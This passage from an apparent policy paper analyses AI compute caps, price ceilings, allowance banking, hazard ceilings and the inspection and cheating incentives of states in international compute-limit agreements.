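So far we have assumed that the danger of extra compute is unrelated to the reason for the high price. But the regulator sells extra allowances only when compute has become unusually valuable, and a technical breakthrough is one of the most likely causes. If the same breakthrough makes models more dangerous, the ceiling allows extra compute just when it could do more harm.

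A cap wouldn't prevent such breakthroughs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and calculates how many would still have been possible under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The expected-damage test therefore has to use the harm expected in years when the price reaches the ceiling, which may be higher than the harm in an average year. If harm in the gentle example is as uncertain as value and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from the unlimited ceiling falls from $45 million to $13 million, and at a correlation of 0.7 it disappears. If harm is four times as uncertain as value, a correlation of 0.18 is enough to eliminate the gain.

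Algorithmic breakthroughs are even more troublesome when there is a threshold, because they lower the training compute at which a model becomes dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover this extra computation.

Suppose a breakthrough makes training 20 percent more efficient. The known threshold then falls from 130 units to about 108, and the reserve of 25 allowances is no longer safe. If one in ten of the years in which the price reaches the ceiling follows such a breakthrough, the reserve crosses the threshold with a probability of 0.8 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent for an unlimited ceiling when the threshold stays fixed. An efficiency gain of 30 percent would lower the threshold to the cap itself.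 *From AGI to ASI* assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, a rate that would produce a 30 percent gain in about three months.

Calero usually sees it as an advantage of taxes that the most valuable uses of AI can continue. In a footnote, he makes an exception for cases where the highest bidders are also the most dangerous, which he thinks is likely if the main worry is AI that speeds up its own development. In those cases, a price ceiling that breaches the cap would let the most dangerous buyers get extra compute. Kang's worst-case argument for a firm limit also weighs against allowing a breach.

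A high price can also have a less worrying cause, such as investor enthusiasm or a new product that sells well without any change in the underlying model. In those years the extra allowances are no more dangerous than usual, and the regulator gives up some benefit by refusing to sell them. It could sell them only after finding out why the price rose, but it would need an answer before training starts, and the developers who know most about a breakthrough are also the ones who want the allowances.

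They would also have reason to hurry if they expected the regulator to tighten the cap in response to the breakthrough. Murray and colleagues worry about such a run on the ceiling in carbon markets, and they cite the US sulfur dioxide market as evidence that firms look ahead. Its allowance price began climbing in 2004, when officials were debating a tighter cap that would take effect only in 2010, and later settled at about twice its earlier level.

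Making the extra allowances expire at the end of the year doesn't fully solve this. In the invented example, developers could cover this year's 100 units with extra allowances at $70 million each and save all 100 ordinary ones. The following year, they could use 200 units even though the cap is still 100. To prevent that, the regulator has to limit the number of extra allowances or stop developers from saving ordinary ones.

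### The political case for a ceiling

The usual argument for a ceiling is that it limits the cost. Under the cap alone, a shock of $60 million would push the allowance price to $110 million. With an unlimited ceiling at $70 million, developers would buy 40 extra units. These would be worth $3.6 billion to them and would do $2.2 billion of expected harm if damage is gentle and has no threshold. Calero similarly argues that taxes give more certainty about the economic cost, whereas a cap that is too strict could devastate the industry.

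A price ceiling may also help get a cap adopted. According to Jacoby and Ellerman, American supporters of a ceiling hoped it would answer the objection that the targets in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost too much, and so make ratification more likely.

A limited reserve may win more support than an unlimited ceiling. Murray and colleagues recount that seventeen environmental groups wrote to the US president in 1997 to oppose an unlimited ceiling. In 2008, leading environmental groups, including some of the seventeen, supported a climate bill with a limited reserve.

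The strongest political argument for letting the price ceiling breach the cap is that a government may abandon a cap that becomes too expensive. In the invented example, suppose the legislature repeals the cap whenever the allowance price exceeds $90 million. After repeal, developers would use at least 190 units. The table shows the yearly chance of repeal and of crossing the threshold.

| | Cap alone | Reserve of 25 | Unlimited ceiling |
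|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | 2.3% | 0.06% | 0 |
| Crossing a threshold at 130 units | 2.3% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Crossing a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 units | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The cap alone is now the most dangerous choice, and the reserve is the safest. If the threshold is known, the reserve is safer than the cap alone no matter how unlikely repeal is, because it makes very high prices rarer without crossing the threshold itself. If the threshold is unknown, the reserve is safer only if repeal is at least 74 percent likely once the price passes $90 million. Otherwise the extra units are a greater danger than repeal. So the political argument can justify a reserve even when the harm would be catastrophic, but it depends on a confident forecast of how politicians will behave.

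Calero's account of slowdowns gives another reason to expect pressure on a strict limit. While a limit holds, chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers could make an ever larger jump in capability by exceeding it. He calls this an overhang and argues that it makes a limit harder to enforce and more tempting to break. Selling extra allowances would reduce this pressure somewhat, but only by allowing some of the progress the limit was meant to prevent.

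A government can reduce the pressure without allowing more compute by giving developers free allowances or refunding some of the auction revenue as a fixed sum. Either would lower their bills while leaving the price of one more unit unchanged. That would help with complaints about cost, but developers could still complain that they can't train the models they want.

For an international limit, an exit clause may serve some of the same purpose as a price ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a country is more likely to violate an agreement capping training compute if the agreement leaves it too little room to exit. He would let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Unlike a price ceiling, a notice period gives the other countries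 time to respond before any extra training starts.

Finke wants the conditions for relaxing a limit to be easy to verify and to reflect accurately whether the risk has fallen. An allowance price is easy to verify, since everyone can see when it reaches $70 million, but it is a poor condition because it measures what compute is worth to developers, not whether training has become safer.

A ceiling also gives lobbyists another rule to try to change. California's carbon market has had a price ceiling since 2017, with unlimited new allowances once the price reaches it. In *A baffling proposal for California's cap-and-trade program* (2025), the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) criticized a plan to lower that ceiling sharply. The price had never reached even the lower level at which reserve allowances become available, but EDF warned that a much lower ceiling would turn the program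 into a "backdoor carbon tax". The risk from lobbying depends partly on who can change the price. Weitzman noted that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, the prices are more flexible but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

Denmark's carbon program for power companies had a low price ceiling from the start. According to Jacoby and Ellerman, the cap was about 30 percent below average mid-1990s emissions, but companies could exceed it for about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. They describe the result as a tax with tradable exemptions. When a strict cap and a low ceiling conflict, they expect the price part of the policy to be abandoned first. That would reassure a regulator who fears catastrophe, but developers couldn't rely on the promised cost limit.

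Another weakness is that the lowest ceiling applies to everyone if countries let developers trade allowances across borders. With a ceiling of $70 million in one country and $200 million in another, developers in the second country would buy from the first whenever the price rose above $70 million. Jacoby and Ellerman conclude that an efficient international market would require countries to agree on a common ceiling or remove their ceilings.

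Environmental groups object that a price ceiling weakens the incentive to invent cleaner technology. Under a compute cap, this objection partly becomes an argument for a ceiling. A high allowance price encourages developers to invent more efficient algorithms, which make every permitted operation more powerful, and a ceiling might slow this by holding the price down. The effect is probably small, since developers already gain a lot from efficiency without a cap.

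### Repairs after a breach

Supporters of ceilings have proposed several ways to make up for the extra units. Each was designed for harm that builds up slowly.

Borrowing takes the extra allowances out of later caps. If developers use 120 units this year, next year's cap falls from 100 to 80, so the total over two years stays at 200. The Kyoto Protocol required a country to make up 1.3 tons in the next period for every ton over its target. At that rate, next year's cap would be 74 units.

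Borrowing can't undo the crossing of a threshold, and neither can surrendering missing allowances a year late. If the shock is permanent, as a breakthrough would be, borrowing may not even restore the total across years. After a permanent shock of $40 million, developers want 120 units every year at the $70 million ceiling. The regulator lowers the second year's cap to 80 and has to sell 40 extra allowances, then lowers the third year's cap to 60 and has to sell 60. Developers keep using 120 units, and the debt grows by 20 each year. With a limited reserve, the regulator could enforce repayment, but the price would rise to $110 million in the second year, which would increase the pressure to cancel the debt.

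The regulator could instead spend the revenue on reductions elsewhere. California must spend the money from any sales at its ceiling on offsets, which are emission cuts outside the capped market. In the Kyoto negotiations, some economists proposed spending such revenue on cuts in the following commitment period, years after the excess emissions.

Suppose developers buy 20 extra units of compute at $70 million each, which raises $1.4 billion. If developers outside the market would give up training for $50 million a unit, the regulator could use that money to pay them to give up 28 units, and total compute would fall by eight. This can work if the danger depends on total compute, the sellers intended to train, and they stop before the extra training begins. Intentions are hard to prove, because anyone can announce a training run to be paid for canceling it. If the danger comes from the largest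 run, canceling 28 small projects abroad does not make that run safer.

Refunding the revenue doesn't reduce harm. A fixed payment to developers or the public leaves the amount of compute unchanged. A refund for each unit used would increase harm, because a developer that pays $70 million and gets $20 million back behaves as if the price were $50 million. The government also couldn't save enough of the revenue to compensate victims. Sales at the ceiling in the gentle example bring in about $117 million a year on average, so saving $10 trillion would take about 86,000 years.

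| Repair | Harm builds up over many years | Harm depends on one year's total | One run crosses a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing from later caps | Works if developers repay | Fails | Fails |
| Buying reductions elsewhere | Works if the reductions are real | Works if they also come first | Fails |
| Refunding revenue | Doesn't reduce harm | Doesn't reduce harm | Doesn't reduce harm |

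Spending the revenue from extra allowances on inspectors or safety research could make later training safer, but it would come too late for the run those allowances made possible. If harm is irreversible, the regulator has to prevent it when deciding whether to sell the allowances.

### A checklist for a proposed ceiling

1. Estimate the expected marginal damage of the last extra unit that developers could buy, counting only years in which the price would reach the ceiling. If the damage exceeds the ceiling price, raise the price or sell fewer allowances.

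2. Divide the ceiling's expected yearly gain by the yearly chance that it leads developers across a danger threshold. If the loss could plausibly be larger than the result, reject the ceiling.

3. Repeat the calculation with fat-tailed shocks. An unlimited ceiling that passes only under a bell curve isn't safe enough for catastrophic harm.

4. Add the full reserve to the cap and convert the total to effective compute at the end of the period, allowing for fast algorithmic progress. The result should stay below the lowest threshold that the regulator takes seriously. If no such level exists, don't sell a reserve unless repeal of the cap is the greater danger.

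5. Apply the limit on each model to the extra allowances, so that one developer can't use them all on a single run.

6. Find out why the price rose before releasing any allowances. If a technical breakthrough is a plausible cause, wait until someone has assessed how dangerous it is.

7. Check whether developers can save ordinary allowances while using extra ones, and whether a linked market has a lower ceiling.

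8. Estimate how likely the government is to repeal the cap at very high prices, and consider whether refunds or free allowances would prevent that without adding compute.

9. Find out who can lower the ceiling price, and how quickly they could do it under pressure from developers.

10. Give no credit for borrowing, purchases or refunds unless they reduce the danger before the extra training starts.

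## Revising the limit as algorithms, rivals and risk estimates change

Even a well-chosen tax or cap goes out of date. In the invented example, a tax of $50 million a unit and a cap of 100 units initially allow the same amount of compute. Suppose every unit then becomes worth $20 million more each year, and the regulator changes neither the tax nor the cap.

| | Compute under the $50 million tax | Allowance price under the cap of 100 | Compute without any limit |
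|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | $50 million | 150 |
| After one year | 120 | $70 million | 170 |
| After two years | 140 | $90 million | 190 |
| After three years | 160 | $110 million | 210 |

Compute grows by 60 percent in three years under the tax, while the cap holds it constant. But under the cap the allowance price more than doubles, and so does the reward for cheating. A price ceiling of $70 million, with unlimited allowances available at that price, is meant for exceptional years but would be in constant use after the first year. By the end of the third year, developers would be using 140 units.

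The regulator would have to raise the tax to $110 million to hold compute at 100 units for three years. Holding capability constant is much harder. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about 4 units can do after three years what 100 units did at the start. The regulator could then issue 4 allowances under a cap, but under a tax it would need to know that the right rate is now about $206 million.

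### Unused chips and better algorithms

The cap also holds back more training the longer it lasts. In the example, lifting the cap at the start would raise compute from 100 units to 150, while lifting it after three years would raise compute to 210. Calero warns that capabilities can "snap back" when a limit ends, rising faster for a while than they would have without it.

The size of the possible jump depends on whether the cap holds compute or capability constant. At the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, after two years under a fixed FLOP cap, developers could afford about 14 times the compute allowed and would already have used the ninefold gain from better algorithms. If the regulator instead cut the cap to a third each year to hold capability constant, the jump would be about 127-fold.

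Both figures assume that investors keep buying chips they can't use for training. If investment stopped growing and only cheaper hardware added to the backlog, the jumps would be about twofold and twentyfold. Calero notes that a limit lasting several years would reduce demand for chips and therefore slow hardware progress, though he isn't confident about the size of this effect.

He therefore objects to short pauses. Preparation is most useful in what he calls a critical window, when models are close to a dangerous capability but haven't reached it. A six-month pause before the window may not lengthen it, and the rebound may even shorten it. He prefers a cap that rises slowly while developers pass through the window. A full pause could still be right if danger arrives abruptly or nobody can predict it.

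In the economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress delays the end of that period by only 5.2 months, because compute keeps growing during the pause and developers then catch up quickly. The pause still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing in that time, because developers spend less time operating highly capable models. This reduction occurs only if the pause starts before about month 13, and it assumes that a given advance is equally risky at any speed. If faster advances are riskier, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful.

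### Schedules, formulas and reviews

A schedule announced in advance lets developers plan and gives lobbyists fewer occasions to intervene, but it depends on a forecast of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the cap falls to a third of its previous level each year because the regulator expects efficiency to triple. If efficiency instead rises sixfold each year, permitted effective compute doubles annually and reaches eight times the intended level after three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, effective compute falls to 30 percent of the intended level over the same period, and society loses useful training.

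A schedule with an end date has another weakness. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for larger projects. The date also gives opponents of renewal something to organize around.

The regulator could correct a bad forecast with a formula that divides its target for effective compute by the latest measured efficiency gain. But published estimates of that gain differ widely, and developers, who learn about new methods first, could withhold their results until after the measurement. More frequent corrections would limit how much effective compute grows between them. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute triples before each annual correction but grows by only about a third before each quarterly one. If efficiency rises 16-fold each year, effective compute doubles every quarter.

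Other inputs to a formula are easier to measure but less informative. The price of allowances, for example, could rise after either a dangerous breakthrough or a harmless investment boom. A rule that adds allowances when their price is high would loosen the cap after the breakthrough, while a rule that removes them would tighten it even after the boom. Finke considers relaxing a limit after a period with few harmful AI incidents. But opponents of relaxation could provoke incidents, and a good record with today's models is weak evidence about larger ones.

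A review can take account of evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the formula. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is an idealized version that assumes the regulator updates promptly and correctly. Real regulators are slower, so Calero suggests automatic triggers, such as one based on how much AI speeds up its own development. Governments may also disagree with experts, and with each other, about which dangers count. One government might relax the limit once misuse is under control, while another still worries about unemployment.

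Finke proposes a five-year international limit, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they can't agree on that either, and the limit then lapses by default, any member can end it by rejecting every proposal.

Calero also describes a compromise in which the limit follows a path set in advance unless someone overrides it. For catastrophic harm, the path should tighten by default, because if the regulator deadlocks, a limit that is too loose may lead to irreversible harm, while one that is too tight for a year means society loses some useful training that year.

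### Saving allowances for later years

A cap can also adjust by itself if developers may save allowances for later years or borrow allowances from those years. Weitzman asked in 2018 whether this flexibility improves on both a fixed tax and a fixed cap. In his model, the regulator sets its policy for two periods before it knows the shocks to costs. Firms know both shocks from the start and can move allowances freely between the periods. He chose these assumptions to favor saving and borrowing, yet either the fixed tax or the fixed cap always does better, except when there is a tie.

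The proof is short. Let z₁ and z₂ be the shocks to the value of compute in two successive years, with v and d again the slopes of marginal value and marginal damage. Compared with a fixed cap in each year, the two alternatives gain on average

fixed tax: (v − d) × average of (z₁² + z₂²) / (2v²)

saving and borrowing: (v − d) × average of (z₁ − z₂)² / (4v²)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (v − d) × average of (z₁ + z₂)² / (4v²). All three expressions have the same sign as v − d. The tax is therefore best and the fixed cap worst if value falls faster than damage rises, with saving and borrowing in between. The order reverses if damage rises faster than value falls.

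In the invented example, the tax does $300 million better than yearly caps over two years if damage is gentle and $1,200 million worse if it is steep. The result of saving and borrowing depends on how the two shocks are related.

| Shocks in the two years | Gain from saving and borrowing, gentle damage | Gain from saving and borrowing, steep damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | $150 million | −$600 million |
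| Always opposite | $300 million | −$1,200 million |

When both years are equally good or bad, nobody gains from moving allowances between them.

In a footnote, Weitzman considers harm that depends only on the two-year total. In that case, letting firms save and borrow permits always works better than yearly caps, but he expects a tax to work better than both because one year's damage curve would be fairly flat.

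Saved allowances are a more serious problem for dangers that depend on the size of the largest run, which his model doesn't cover. Suppose a leading developer receives 20 allowances a year, uses 10 and saves 10. After four years it has saved 40, and in the fifth it can use 60 on one run without exceeding its total allocation. It would also need enough chips, but they are easier to find when a cap leaves some idle.

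Better algorithms make waiting more attractive. If efficiency triples each year, an allowance saved for four years covers 81 times as much effective compute as it did when issued. The regulator could cancel this gain by cutting the value of saved allowances by two-thirds each year. The developer's 40 saved units would then count as about 5, and its largest possible run would be 25 units instead of 60. Banning saving would be simpler, and the separate limit on each model should apply in either case.

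Saved allowances also delay the effect of a lower cap. If developers hold 40 saved allowances when the regulator cuts the cap from 100 units to 60, they can still use 100 units the following year.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A regulator that expects its risk estimates to change could limit risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares this approach with rules that divide up a developer's compute, assuming nobody knows how much safety research reduces risk.

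One such rule holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and reserves 25 percent for safety research. This fixes when developers reach each level of capability, so the risk is higher if safety research proves less effective than expected. Under a ceiling on the monthly hazard, developers have to slow down until they know enough about safety to stay below it, so the risk stays bounded but the delay varies. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive.

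Long delays might let a rival overtake, so the regulator may also want to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The scenario runs from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from merely operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling.

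Reducing that hazard to the ceiling takes almost six halvings. With all compute devoted to safety research at the assumed productivity, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

Gan proposes a policy that can keep both if productivity is at least 69 percent of that level. For the first 12 months, developers use all their compute for safety research. They then follow the original development path a year late. Because compute quadruples in that year, they need only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of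 AI services, including everything in the first two years. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

These figures are based on judgments, not measurements. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the 12-month limit from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The assumed productivity comes from the same group's view that regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent. Other forecasters put the risk far lower. If the 18 months were 36, customers would lose 43 percent of services over five years under the same policy, instead of 13 percent.

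Enforcing the ceiling would also require measuring the monthly hazard, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even a perfectly enforced ceiling would be a weak guarantee, because it allows a combined hazard of about 5 percent a month for three companies. If the hazard stayed at that level for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The 8 percent figure is lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

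### When several states choose

A government that limits compute alone may choose a different instrument than a group of governments would choose together. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) studies states that harm one another and set their policies independently. If their uncertainties are unrelated, each state does best by applying the original slope rule to its own marginal value and marginal damage.

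Suppose four equal states share the compute and the harm in the steep version of the invented example. Marginal damage rises by $4 million a unit for the whole group, but by only $1 million for each state. Each state has a quarter of the developers, so the value of compute there falls by $4 million a unit, compared with $1 million in the combined market. Each state acting alone would therefore choose a tax, although the group would do better with a joint cap and international trading. This calculation assumes the states' shocks are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI because discoveries spread quickly. Each state can make this choice without observing the others' compute, so separate taxes are likely if treaty talks fail.

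For climate change, Weitzman argued in 2014 that states should negotiate one minimum carbon price instead of a quota for each country. Each government benefits from a generous quota for itself, whereas one that votes for a higher common price accepts higher costs at home but also gets larger emissions cuts from everyone else. Each country keeps its own revenue from the carbon price, so the talks don't have to settle who pays whom.

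That argument is weaker for compute if states can't fully observe one another. A government could collect the agreed tax and quietly return the money to its developers as subsidies. The other members would have to inspect both its data centers and its budget, while a cap would require them to count only compute. A common price would also leave the total amount of compute uncertain, which matters if there is a danger threshold.

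### Known and unknown thresholds

A danger threshold can help states cooperate if they know where it is. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten players. Each player could contribute money towards a shared target, and everyone lost a large sum if the group fell short. When the players knew that the target was 150 contributions, most groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. In a 2014 experiment, they narrowed the range and found that groups often cooperated again once the uncertainty was small enough.

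A known threshold makes each player's contribution decisive. Suppose a catastrophe would cost four states $100 billion, shared equally, and their combined compute use is just below a known threshold. A state that uses one more unit of compute gains $50 million and loses $25 billion, so it complies if it expects the others to. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere in the next 1,000 units, the same unit adds $100 million of expected harm, of which that state bears only $25 million. Each state then gains by using more compute, even though the group loses overall.

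If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, each state's share of the expected harm is $2.5 billion per unit, far more than the unit is worth. Self-interest would then be enough to stop all four states, even with the threshold unknown. Cooperation could still fail if governments thought the risk was much smaller, or if they valued a lead over their rivals at billions of dollars.

Poor inspection has much the same effect as an unknown threshold, because members can't tell how close their combined compute is to the dangerous level. Suppose the threshold is 130 units, the treaty allows 100, and each state could secretly exceed its allowance by 40 percent. The true total could then be 140. To stay below 130 in the worst case, members would have to set the limit at about 92 units.

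### Inspection as compute grows

Inspection has to improve during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research while their stock of chips keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats at the beginning, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap in capability stays the same during compliance, but the leader has much less time to discover the cheating and respond.

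Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. A country caught in time gets only the racing payoff, so a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which makes inspection more expensive. Neither country will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so in Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

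The payoffs and costs are illustrative. With these values, deterrence may guarantee little, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection and cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. If one successful breakout could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that only makes cheating unprofitable may not be safe enough.

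Countries of similar strength have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and the two would never reach an agreement at the basic inspection cost, though they would at half that cost. An agreement can also last longer if it commits both countries to the same verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. In the main example, this commitment extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5.

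Slower growth in the stock of chips would give both countries more time. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, Gan's agreement ends after 10.9 months. Calero rejects limits on chip factories because he expects them to cause overwhelming collateral damage. Without such limits, countries that want a long pause would need either inspections that get faster or cheaper each year or a planned date for raising the cap before the time to respond runs out.
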